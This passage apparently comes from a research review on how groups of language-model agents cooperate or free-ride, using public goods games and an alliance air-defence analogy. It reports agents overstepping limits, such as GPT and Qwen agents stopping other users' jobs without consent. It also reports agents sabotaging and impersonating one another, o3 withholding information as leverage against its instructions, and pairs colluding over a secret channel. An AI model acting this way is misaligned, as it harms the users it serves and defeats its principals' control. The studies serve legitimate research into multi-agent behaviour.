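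The study measured success by low regret, the gap between what an agent achieved and the best it could have achieved given what everyone else did. When agents were told to benefit their faction without harming the group's overall result, factions that included the provisioner had an average regret of 0.02 to 0.08, while factions made up only of departments averaged 0.20 to 0.32. Departments had too few actions available to do much for themselves.

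When told to damage the whole group, factions with the provisioner raised the group's regret from a normal level below 0.10 to between 0.16 and 0.30. Departments running GPT models raised it to between 0.13 and 0.20. With departments running another model, Kimi K2, regret was only 0.07, which is about normal. The exact values are uncertain because each condition had only five random set-ups. Still, they suggest that in an alliance, the agent that allocates shared interceptors would need the closest guarding. That agent's loyalty may matter more than whether the alliance has 4 members or 16.

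Factions also have internal coordination problems. In a simulation of software teams, Nakamura and colleagues told factions to persuade other agents, for example by claiming authority. This usually helped the faction, but in the worst cases it more than doubled its regret, because the faction's members all pursued the same attractive task.

Whether factions form without encouragement is less clear. Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models by giving two agents with ordinary instructions a secret channel. With 11 of the models, the pair gained an advantage over the other agents compared with a group without the channel. But that is close to the half that would show some gain by chance if the channel had no effect. When the instructions told the pair to maximise its joint reward, 15 of the 19 models showed a gain, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

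### The missing experiment on unequal blocs

No published experiment appears to have set AI blocs of unequal size against each other. The teams in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* had three members each. O'Neill and colleagues used four players with no fixed teams and left the effect of group size to future work. The factions studied by Nakamura and colleagues had no external rival.

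An experiment that filled the gap could use blocs of 4 and 16 agents that run the same model, play a public goods game for 20 rounds and compete for a prize. To find out why the blocs differ, the experimenters would have to change one condition at a time:

| Comparison | What it would isolate |
|---|---|
| No prize, or a prize for reaching a fixed target | The effect of having a target |
| A fixed target, or a live rival that contributes about as much | The effect of the rival itself |
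| A bloc of 4, or a bloc of 16, against the same opponent | The combined effect of headcount and resources |
| One unit per agent, or the same total for each bloc | The effect of resources |
| A prize that winners divide, or one that each enjoys in full | The incentive to expel members |
| Fixed membership, or freedom to join the other bloc | The effect of having somewhere else to go |

The experimenters would have to give the agents the same instructions throughout, including whether to care about their own score or the bloc's. They would also need to hold either the multiplier or the marginal return constant and report which, since the choice can reverse the effect of group size.

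If a rival holds blocs together, members should contribute more against a live opponent than toward an equally demanding target, and the difference should last into the later rounds. If Riker is right, expulsions and desertions should be most common in the bloc of 16 when the winners divide the prize, and rare when they do not. The same bloc could do both, contributing more during the contest and breaking up once it was sure of winning.

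Each condition would need many separate contests, because agents in the same contest influence each other and so aren't independent observations. In Goren and Bornstein's sessions with talk, some pairs of teams contributed nothing and others almost everything. If average contributions varied between contests with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, about 35 contests per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 points. Each condition that pits 4 agents against 16 for 20 rounds per contest would then require 14,000 decisions.

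## Whether the agents answer to one party or to many

A bloc of 16 agents can belong to 16 allied states or to a single state that runs all of them, and the agents face different problems in each case.

### One principal or sixteen

In the public goods game with k = 2, each unit that one of 16 agents contributes to the pot returns 0.125 to every agent. If each agent serves a different state, a state loses 0.875 on every unit its agent contributes. If all 16 serve one state, that state collects every share and gets back 2 for each unit, so it wants all its agents to contribute.

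More generally, if m principals each run an equal share of the n agents, a principal that pays one unit collects k/n from each of its n/m agents. Its return is k/m, and the number of agents cancels out:

| Agents | Principals | Return to the principal that pays one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.125 |
| 64 | 4 | 0.5 |

A bloc of 64 agents that answer to 4 principals therefore has the same incentive to free-ride as the alliance of 4 states with one agent each.

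Allies also have to bargain. Suppose one air-defence plan is worth 3 to each of 8 northern states and 1 to each of 8 southern states, another plan reverses these values, and having no common plan is worth 0. A single state that owned the whole network would get 32 from either plan, so it would not matter which one its agents chose. All 16 allies prefer either plan to none, but each agent can gain 2 for its state by holding out until the other camp gives in. If both camps hold out, everyone gets 0. An agent may also understate how many interceptors its state can spare, which would be pointless if one state owned all the interceptors.

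The single state's agents may still miscoordinate by mistakenly following different plans. The state avoids the other problems only if its instructions convey its whole goal. If it orders each agent to protect one sector regardless of the consequences, the 16 agents will compete for the same interceptors.

### A separate agent for each user

The most direct evidence on many principals is *Worse Together*, which Paliskara and colleagues published through the Anthropic Fellows Program in November 2026. They compared a "coordinator", one agent that serves every user, with teams in which each user has a separate agent. Some teams could exchange messages and others, the "silent" teams, could not. The users had different goals but drew on one resource in each of four simulated environments:

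- **Computing budget:** This is the case of 4 to 16 researchers with too small a budget, described earlier. The score is the value of the finished jobs.
- **Merge queue:** Four programmers each want a fix added to shared software before a deadline, but the one or two machines that test the fixes cannot get through them all.
- **Clinic:** Between 17 and 52 agents each act for a caller to a fully booked clinic. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent has to move a routine appointment and rebook the person who held it.
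- **Personal assistant:** 4, 8 or 16 people share a food order or a booking, and one of them makes a particular request. The score is how often the final order honours it.

The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max, though not every model ran in every environment. The researchers normally ran each of the 77 scenarios 20 times per arrangement. All but the three merge-queue scenarios make up MAMUBench, a benchmark for testing other models in the same way.

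The coordinator did better than the team in every environment. For the two Claude models, the average scores, as a percentage of the best possible result, were:

| Environment | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team with messages | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |
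| Personal assistant | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

The loss ranges from 9 to 44 percentage points. Silent teams did far worse with the computing budget, reaching 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. They also rarely honoured the request in the personal assistant environment.

These gaps reflect more than divided loyalty, because the coordinator could see every user's request. The clinic comparison is also biased towards the coordinator, because the researchers selected scenarios that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle.

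### Stalling as teams grow

Paliskara and colleagues report the effect of team size in detail only for the computing budget. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. The number of agents that acted changed little, going from about 2.6 to 1.6 with Sonnet 5 and from about 3.3 to 4 with GPT-5.6-sol.

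Larger teams also scored lower. Lower scores were associated with fewer active agents, later first actions and, most of all, more computing used on jobs that never finished. Some teams stopped early. In 96% of runs with 16 GPT-5.6-terra agents, no agent tried to act in the last third of the night.

The jobs started automatically, and unless someone cut the less valuable ones, they used up the budget before the important ones could finish. An agent that left its own user's jobs running was behaving as a free-rider would, but it may have assumed that another agent would make the cuts. Adding a team leader raised scores at every group size, so Paliskara and colleagues favour the explanation that no agent took responsibility for setting priorities.

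The teams of 4, 8 and 16 worked on different scenarios, so some of the decline in larger teams could come from harder problems. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the coordinator faced the same scenarios and clearly beat the teams of 8 and 16. But each additional agent also added a user, so the experiment doesn't show whether 16 agents working for one researcher would also have stalled.

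### Divided loyalty or poor communication

One budget scenario shows how little real conflict there could be. Four researchers wanted a total of 288 million output tokens from a budget of 100 million. Rosa, who wanted 90 million, told her agent that she could wait until Friday. Omar, who wanted 72 million, told his to drop as many jobs as necessary. If their agents had reported this and yielded, the excess would have fallen from 188 million to 26 million, and only that remainder would have required concessions from researchers who had not already offered them.

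Divided loyalty is easier to see in the merge queue. The coordinator almost always merged the more valuable of two fixes first, while the teams did so for only 19–49% of pairs, as one would expect if each agent pushed its own user's fix. To test this, the researchers told every agent that the four fixes were one release, that only the most valuable set counted and that they should rank the fixes by value. The average score rose from 81% to about 84% with Opus 5 and from 78% to about 80% with Sonnet 5, still well below the coordinators' scores.

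The shared goal helped less than it should have if divided loyalty had been the main problem. One reason may be that the agents misjudged what was valuable. When the researchers also told agents to judge value by what each user would lose if a fix missed the deadline, and not to argue for moving their own user's fix down the list, Opus 5 teams rose to about 96% and Sonnet 5 teams to about 85%. The agents still had their own users' requests, so the test weakened divided loyalty without removing it.

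In the budget environment, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with these takeovers usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, perhaps because the takeovers made cuts that were needed. In an alliance, an agent that took a neighbour's interceptors without consent might likewise improve the overall defence, but the neighbour might soon leave the alliance.

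Poor communication explains much of the loss in the personal assistant environment. In 94–99% of completed runs, someone sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in only 47–67% did the agent receive it before ordering. Orders honoured the request 56–68% of the time when it arrived before the order and 19–36% of the time when it did not. Late messages can't be the whole problem, since agents that received the request in time still often failed to honour it.

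Ignoring a request was not always selfish. In one scenario, Darius, who has coeliac disease, asked for two cheap side dishes so that his colleagues, the other users, could eat better. Opus 5 teams still made an average of 3.4 changes per run that broke this request.

In the clinic, the cause depended on the model. When each patient gave all the urgent facts in one call, GPT-5.6-sol teams succeeded 92.8% of the time, close to the coordinator's 96.8%. When the facts arrived in several calls to different agents, the teams' success rate fell to 56.9%, while the coordinator's fell only to 92.6%. The teams' loss came mainly from the division of information.

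Opus 5 teams trailed their coordinator by a similar margin in both conditions. Most of the patients they failed to fit in got an appointment on a later day, because the agents were reluctant to move routine bookings. This is close to the opposite of free-riding, since the agents took too little from other people's patients. Over the same scenarios, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81.0% of the time without messages and 69.5% with them.

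### Many agents with one goal

Agents with a single goal often work together poorly too, so divided loyalty is not the only difficulty. Khatua and colleagues found that pairs of coding agents with compatible tasks succeeded about half as often as one agent that did both tasks.

Anthropic's game-building experiment extends this to groups of 10 to 80 agents. All the agents worked on the same project, but their changes to the program conflicted more as the groups grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but only because each agent kept largely to its own files. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 had a high acceptance rate while doing real work on shared files. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were poor. Agents defending separate areas of sky could also keep apart, but they would still have to hand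 over responsibility for a missile that crossed between areas.

A group with one goal can also spend its time organising itself. *50 ИИ-агентов попытались построить цивилизацию в Minecraft, но увязли в бюрократии* (2026), a Russian trade-press article, describes 50 agents running GPT-6.1 Sol that had three hours to build a thriving colony in Minecraft. Zombies killed many of them on the first night. The survivors became absorbed in assigning duties, and four of them took 11 minutes to decide who would fertilise one block of wheat. The researchers, from Y Combinator and Olam Labs, did not report how a smaller colony would have done.

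The same researchers ran one of the few tests in which teams with a single goal faced a rival. In the strategy game Mindustry, GPT agents won six of seven matches against Claude agents. The GPT agents acted more like a collective, while the Claude agents relied on a leader and democratic decisions. Seven matches are too few to rule out chance, and the difference in models, rather than organisation, could also explain the result.

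In *AgentWorld*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave teams of 3 to 20 agents shared tasks that took more than 50 rounds in a simulated world. The best of the four models, all small or older, completed 52% of the tasks. Agents confused their roles, failed to communicate and lost track of the shared plan, although no agent had a reason to cheat.

Adding agents that share a goal may also not improve results enough to justify the cost. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on a programming benchmark, using GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and their scores differed significantly from the single agent's only for GPT 6 Sol at medium effort. Lin's *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) tested six ways of organising a team with the older GPT-4.1. At most one beat a comparable single agent, and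 the other five trailed by 2.56 to 11.29 points.

### Do copies of one model cooperate by default?

Agents that run the same model might trust each other and cooperate even when they serve different states. The best argument for this is that identical agents in identical situations make the same choice, so each agent can expect its copies to do what it does, whether that is contributing or withholding.

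The match doesn't have to be perfect. Let q be how much more likely an ally is to contribute if the agent itself contributes than if it withholds. An agent that contributes can then expect q(n−1) more contributions from its n−1 allies. It does better by contributing if

(k/n)·(1 + q(n−1)) ≥ 1,

which simplifies to

q ≥ (n−k)/(k(n−1)).

The right-hand side equals the minimum discount factor under grim trigger, so it stays below 0.5 when k = 2. By this argument, moderately similar agents could cooperate in a bloc of any size, even in a single round. Decision theorists disagree about whether the argument is sound, because one agent's choice is evidence of what its copies will do but does not cause it.

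Agents that make the same choice can also all make a bad one. Anthropic had copies play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk, and they all defected at the same time. A high q makes it likely that either everyone contributes or nobody does, but it does not determine which.

Copies of the same model can come into conflict when their instructions differ. In an Anthropic experiment, three copies each had to rewrite the same program in a different language. They sabotaged each other, and some disguised their programs as another agent's software. Although the copies shared the same weights, they did not assume that the others meant well. Each model was tested in 120 runs of up to four hours, and every model fell into this kind of conflict before the copies reached any settlement.

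Some of the settlements would trouble a principal too. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to a speed contest between the three versions. The agent for the language Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but favoured Rust, and the losing agents ended the conflict by abandoning what their own users had asked for. Similarly, sixteen states might all praise their agents for reaching an agreement, but some might object once they learned which cities it left uncovered.

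Similarity is a handicap when agents need to do different things. If four agents choose among four sectors at random, they cover all four 9% of the time. If they reason identically from the same information, they all choose the same sector. A single principal can avoid this by numbering its agents and assigning sectors by number. Allies could do the same, but they would first have to agree on who gets which number.

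Copies are also poor at catching each other's mistakes. Suppose three agents vote on whether a radar contact is hostile, and each is wrong 10% of the time. The majority is wrong 2.8% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if all three make the same errors, in which case the vote adds only false confidence. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned each other.

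A mixed bloc might therefore judge better than a uniform one. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* reports that in experiments with eight agents, teams combining GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did best. GPT-4o stuck more closely to its observations, while GPT-5.4 considered more alternative explanations. Allies that buy their agents from different companies would get some of this variety without trying, but their q would be lower.

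### Adding allies and adding copies

One argument that ownership matters more than size is that a single principal has no reason to let its agents free-ride and can replace them with one agent if they get in each other's way. Sixteen allies could switch to one agent only if they all trusted it with their interests. Teams with a common goal can also do very well. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes simulated consultancies and software teams whose solutions were more effective than a single agent's, though less ethical. It also describes flaw-finding agents that worked productively in a group of 45.

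Adding agents causes coordination problems even when one party owns them all, as in the game-building groups. A principal that adds copies can therefore lose through miscoordination, even though it has removed the incentive to free-ride.

The original claim about size is therefore two claims, one about the number of principals and one about the number of agents. Olson's argument is about principals, so it implies that adding allies will lower contributions, but not that adding copies will. Willis and colleagues' simulations also bear on allies, because each user judged an agent by its own payoff. De Marzo and colleagues measured critical group sizes for agents that had no principals to disagree, so their results concern the number of agents. *Worse Together* increased both numbers at once, so its stalling teams don't by themselves support either claim.

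An experiment could separate the effect of the number of principals from that of the number of agents by running two series, both with k held at 2. The first would divide 16 agents among 1, 4 or 16 principals, and the second would give 4 principals a total of 4, 16 or 64 agents. If Olson is right, contributions should fall as principals are added in the first series and stay level in the second, where each principal's return is always 0.5. Any decline in the second series would have to come from the number of agents. None of the published studies has run both series, with or without a rival bloc.

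## Whether more capable agents cooperate in larger groups

If large groups of agents fail because the models are weak, the problem should fade as models improve. For example, the largest group that could reach full agreement was much bigger with Claude 3.5 Sonnet than with Llama 3 70B. But if groups fail because each agent gains by leaving the work to others, better models may only identify that gain sooner. Both could happen in one bloc if 16 capable agents quickly agreed on an air-defence plan and then each held back interceptors.

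Most experiments on this question compare models in groups of a single size, so they show how capability affects cooperation but provide less evidence on whether capability changes the effect of group size.

### Reasoning models and free-riding

*Corrupted by Reasoning* compares reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, with conventional models in a public goods game. Each game had seven agents running the same model and lasted 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens, joined one of two institutions and chose how much to contribute to that institution's pot. The pot was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among the institution's members, so if all seven joined the same one, an agent got back about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed. In one institution, members could then spend tokens to reward or fine each other. Each token spent either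 gave another member 1 token or took away 3. The prompts explained the rules but gave the agents no goal.

| Model | Type | Average contribution, out of 20 | Choices to contribute 5 or less | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Conventional | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Conventional | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Conventional | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | Conventional | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
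| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

Every conventional model contributed more than every reasoning model. The agents' explanations fit this pattern. For example, o1-mini's explanation was that it would earn most by contributing nothing while others contributed. People in the earlier experiment that inspired the design contributed 18.3 on average, about as much as Llama.

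o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort, so the results do not show that more reasoning always lowers contributions. Its choices also became more extreme, however, and its high-effort figure comes from a single run, as does the figure for o1-preview. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so part of the gap may reflect how that company trained them.

Contributing more did not always leave a group better off either. If nobody contributes, each agent ends the round with 40 tokens, and each token contributed adds 0.6 to the group's total. At high effort, o3-mini agents' contributions should therefore have raised their average payoff to about 47.5 tokens, but they ended up with 37. Fines explain the difference, because each one takes a total of 4 tokens from the two agents involved, while a reward only moves a token from one to the other. GPT-4o agents almost never fined each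 other and earned the most.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

In a public goods game, free-riders gain by not contributing. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed that motive in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, where sending information neither helped nor harmed the sender. Ten agents running the same model worked for 20 rounds with 100 pieces of information spread among them. Each agent always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces. Agents could see who held which piece, ask for it and send copies of their own pieces without limit. The prompt told every agent to maximise the whole group's revenue.

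A simple program completed 204 tasks by requesting every missing piece, answering every request and submitting each task as soon as it could. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50% as many. Across eight models, general ability had almost no correlation with performance, though eight models are too few to rule out a link.

To separate inability from unwillingness, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When a program made all the requests, the agents mainly had to decide whether to answer, so a low score suggested that they were unwilling. When a program answered all the requests, the agents had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks, so a low score suggested that they were unable. The table gives the tasks completed as a share of what the simple program achieved:

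| Model | 10 agents, nothing automated | 10 agents, requests automated | 10 agents, answers automated | 20 agents, nothing automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 51% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% | 20% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% | 27% |
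| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 18% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 7% |

o3 could clearly do the work, since it reached 95% when its requests were certain to get an answer. Its private notes also suggest that it withheld information on purpose. In 39% of them, it wrote about withholding pieces, using them as leverage or putting its own tasks first, and one note called a piece "a great bargaining chip". The notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained no such language. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem to o3: it shared readily but was poor at asking and submitting.

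Yadav and colleagues also count o3-mini among the unwilling models, but the evidence is weaker. With nothing automated, it answered 95% of requests, and only 0.1% of its notes contained similar language. Unwillingness alone does not explain why its score fell from 50% to 17% when the program took over making requests. The program asked for every missing piece in every round, so o3-mini may have struggled with so many messages.

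Three changes to the set-up helped some of the models:

- **A bonus for sharing.** Paying the sender 10% of a task's value for each piece raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100, still only about half of the maximum.
- **Explicit instructions.** Telling agents to request what they needed, send what others asked for and submit at once doubled GPT-5-mini's output and raised o3's by 83%.
- **Less information about others.** Hiding the other agents' revenue, public messages and the agent's own earlier notes more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's output, though only to 25 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 15% fewer tasks, a drop that could be chance.

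The most effective fix did not always match the problem found in the automated tests. GPT-5-mini appeared unwilling to help in those tests, but it improved more with instructions than with the bonus. Its apparent unwillingness may have come from a lack of exact instructions on how to help.

### From ten agents to twenty

Yadav and colleagues also doubled the group to 20 agents, which raised the simple program's output to 400 tasks. Seven of the eight models completed more tasks than they had with 10 agents, while DeepSeek-R1 completed no more than before. But the two best performers, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, fell further below the maximum. o3 and GPT-4.1-mini completed about the same low share of the maximum as before.

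The paper reports a steeper decline, with Gemini 2.5 Pro's "pipeline efficiency" falling from 99.8% for 10 agents to 73.2% for 20. But the two figures seem to measure different things. The first is the share of ready tasks that the agents submitted, while the second equals all completed tasks divided by 400.

The decline probably happened because the agents had trouble keeping up with more partners and messages. A growing temptation to free-ride cannot explain it, because agents gained nothing by withholding at either group size. Better models had the same trouble, and it has persisted since, with the GPT-5.6-sol teams in *Worse Together* also stalling as they grew.

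### Contributing out of habit

An agent may also contribute without considering what its contribution achieves. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, using five models of the kind a company might run in large numbers. In their game, six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds a player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p.

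If the players split the target equally, each pays 20 and keeps 20. If nobody pays, each can expect to keep 40(1−p). The group therefore does best by paying nothing when p is below 0.5 and by meeting the target exactly when p is above 0.5.

This difference had little effect on what the models paid. When six copies of a model played together, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite each paid close to 20 at every positive level of risk. Grok 4.20 usually paid far more than the target required. At zero risk, where any payment is wasted, GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing, but the other four paid between 18 and 37.

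In another version, the prompt told each agent that only its own final payoff mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite then paid almost nothing at zero risk, but they still paid about 20 when the risk was 10%. Only GPT-5.6 Luna adjusted strongly to the level of risk, paying 8 at 10% and 20 at 90%. Strong risk aversion could explain an agent's payments at 10% risk but not at zero risk.

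When asked separately which of two strategies would earn more, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly chose correctly, and their answers changed with the risk. But their contributions in the same games hardly changed.

The models reacted to their partners, but often badly. Huynh and colleagues had one model play with five scripted players in 1,000 games. When the partners never contributed, the group could not reach its target, so the best reply was to contribute nothing. Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed 8 units on average before it stopped, while Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 each contributed about 30. The models played perfectly in only 186 games, all of them games in which the equal split happened to be the best reply.

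Mixing models made groups more likely to miss the target. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite never missed it, because nearly all of them contributed 2 in every round. When one Qwen3-235B agent replaced one of the six, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen3-235B usually contributed nothing in the last round, and splitting the target exactly leaves no surplus to cover a missing contribution.

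Every group had six players, so the study does not show how group size affects these results. A larger group has more members who might skip a payment, but each of the others has to contribute less to cover a missed one. Making up 2 missing units takes 0.4 units from each of five partners, or about 0.13 from each of fifteen.

Huynh and colleagues varied the size of the population from which they drew groups of six. In their simulation, agents copied the models of those that earned more. When the population was a single group of six, copying favoured whichever model contributed least. At 90% risk, the resulting groups met the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. Such a group resembles an alliance whose states compare results only with each other. When the groups were drawn at random from 30 agents, copying favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at 50% and 90% risk.

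### Competing for limited capacity

Allied agents can also fail by taking too much, for example if all 16 try to use the same radio channel at once. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) studied this problem with groups of three or four agents that could not communicate. In each round, an agent either asked for one unit of a limited supply or held back. Asking earned a point if total demand stayed within the supply and lost a point otherwise. Holding back had the opposite payoffs.

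If four agents each toss a coin to decide whether to request one of two available units, demand exceeds supply in 31% of rounds. Demand exceeded supply in 53.8% of rounds for groups of smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, and in 72.5% for groups of larger models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

This is weak evidence that capability caused the harm. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs also differed in the personalities they gave the agents and in how they added randomness. Personality had a large effect. When three agents running large models competed for one unit, overload was 25% with prompts to be cautious and 89% with prompts to be optimistic.

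The scoring also gave agents little reason to prevent an overload. If three of the four agents ask for the two units, each of the three loses a point. If one of them had held back, it would have prevented the overload but still lost a point, because agents are penalized for holding back when there is no overload.

Mori and Johnson suggest that capable models overload the supply because they reason alike and ask at the same moments. This would matter more in a larger group. If n agents each ask with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices, the variance of total demand is

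np(1−p)[1 + (n−1)ρ].

With p = 0.5 and independent choices, total demand typically varies by 25% of the group's size among 4 agents and by 6% among 64. With a correlation of 0.2 between choices, it varies by 32% among 4 agents and 23% among 64. Demand is therefore much steadier in a large group than in a small one when agents choose independently, but correlation removes most of that advantage.

However, in the runs where all the agents had the same personality, their choices were nearly uncorrelated. The agents overloaded the supply mainly because they asked too often. Three independent agents that each asked in 80% of rounds would overload a supply of one unit 90% of the time.

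The "tribes" that Mori and Johnson describe are styles of play, not factions whose members joined forces. Mori and Johnson identified them by sorting 154 agents after the games. About half of the agents asked in most rounds, a quarter moderately often and a quarter rarely. Agents in the same tribe could come from separate games, and their prompts influenced which tribe they ended up in.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, built factions into the game. Each of the seven agents used a tiny language model, such as GPT-2, to predict the next level of demand from recent ones, and had a disposition to follow the prediction or do the opposite. In the most sophisticated version, agents adjusted their dispositions by trial and error, and a separate program grouped agents with similar dispositions into factions. Most often, this produced two opposing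 factions of three and one agent on its own.

The best version depended on the ratio of units to agents. When there were fewer than about half as many units as agents, overloads were rarest when agents asked at random, each with a probability equal to the number of units per agent. Above that ratio, the sophisticated agents did better and hardly ever overloaded the supply. Johnson found the same reversal with 11 and 15 agents.

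The effect of factions also depended on the number of units. With 15 agents, factions reduced overload by 12 percentage points when there were 6 units, but increased it by 9 points when there were 10. Opposing factions kept all the agents from asking at once, which helped when units were scarce. When units were plentiful, agents acting in blocs made demand vary more than it needed to.

The reversal may come more from the game's design than from the agents' sophistication. Johnson spread the starting dispositions evenly, so agents that followed their predictions roughly cancelled out those that opposed them, and about half of the agents requested a unit at any time, whatever the capacity. Requests from three or four of the seven agents overload a supply of 2 but leave one or two units of a supply of 5 unused. The overload measure does not count unused units.

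For an alliance, capacity per member matters more than the number of members. If 4 states share three radio channels and 12 more join, capacity per member falls from 0.75 to 0.19. If the new states bring capacity in the same proportion, it stays at 0.75.

### Where the findings conflict

The five studies treat capability differently. *Corrupted by Reasoning* compares reasoning models with conventional ones, Yadav and colleagues use a ranking based on people's preferences between chatbots, and Mori and Johnson compare larger models with smaller ones. Johnson also changes how the agents learn and form groups, and Huynh and colleagues do not rank their models. The studies therefore do not replicate a single finding that more capable models cooperate less.

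o1-mini's free-riding and the wasted payments of Claude Haiku 4.5 may look contradictory, but the agents' goals could explain much of the difference. The prompts in *Corrupted by Reasoning* set no goal, and o1-mini argued from its own payoff. Claude Haiku 4.5 paid at zero risk under a prompt that spoke of a shared target the group "must" reach, and it stopped when told to care only about its own payoff. A capable agent may pursue its principal's interest more precisely, which would mean more free-riding if the principal is one of 16 states and less if it owns the whole bloc. o3 remains a counterexample, since it withheld help although its instructions put the group first.

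Greater capability can also help agents agree without removing the incentive to free-ride. De Marzo and colleagues' agents had nothing to gain from disagreeing, but an agent in a public goods game may understand what would be best for the group and still earn more by contributing nothing.

Better reasoning might make group size matter where it didn't before. An agent that always contributes an equal share does so in a bloc of 4 or 64, even though its marginal return is lower in the larger bloc. An agent that calculates its return might withhold only in the larger bloc. But it might also work out that its allies will stop contributing if it withholds, which can make contributing worthwhile at any size if errors are rare. No study in this group tests which calculation would determine the agent's choice.

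Newer models may behave differently from most of those tested. Developers have since replaced all the commercial models used in *Corrupted by Reasoning* and in the experiments by Yadav and colleagues and by Mori and Johnson. Johnson's tiny models were already far behind the best when he used them. Huynh and colleagues tested the most recent set, but they chose models suited to running many agents rather than the strongest available. The evidence that reasoning encourages free-riding comes from early reasoning models, while the newer models in Huynh and colleagues' study more often contributed too readily.

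## Which rules keep a large coalition from breaking up

An alliance can change its agents' incentives by adopting rules that penalize members for withholding contributions or make each member's contribution depend on the others'. States have used such rules in treaties, which have to last even though members can usually leave.

### How many members a treaty can hold

*Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1993) and *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) examine when a treaty can last without outside enforcement. Both call a coalition stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Here, a coalition is the set of agents that have agreed to contribute. It may be only part of an alliance, whose other members benefit from those contributions.

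In the public goods game with k = 2, suppose s of the n agents form a coalition and decide jointly whether to contribute. Each unit contributed returns 2/n to every agent, so the members together get back 2s/n. Contributing is worthwhile for the coalition if s is at least n/2, and the stable coalition size is the smallest whole number that meets this condition.

With 5 agents, the stable coalition has 3 members. Each member ends with 1.2, rather than the 1 it would have if nobody contributed. If one leaves, the other two would get back only 0.8 between them for each unit they contributed, so they stop contributing and the leaver ends with 1. Each member is therefore pivotal, because the others contribute only if it stays.

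A fourth member would not be pivotal, because the other three would still gain by contributing if it left. It would get 1.6 by staying and 2.2 by leaving. The threat to stop contributing if anyone leaves works only in a coalition of the minimum size, because the remaining members of a larger one would hurt themselves by stopping.

With 65 agents, the stable coalition has 33 members, and each gains only about 0.015. Each additional member raises the coalition's joint return on a unit by 2/n, which is 0.4 among 5 agents but 0.03 among 65, so a large coalition can stop growing just after it breaks even. For odd n, the gain per member is exactly 1/n. If membership also lowered each member's payoff by 0.02 in the group of 65, perhaps because of extra messages, the coalition would be pointless.

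The result looks different if the marginal return stays at 0.4 as the group grows:

| Agents | Multiplier | Stable coalition | Gain per member | Gain per outsider | Gain per agent if all contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 65 | 2 | 33 | 0.015 | 1.015 | 1 |
| 65 | 26 | 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 25 |

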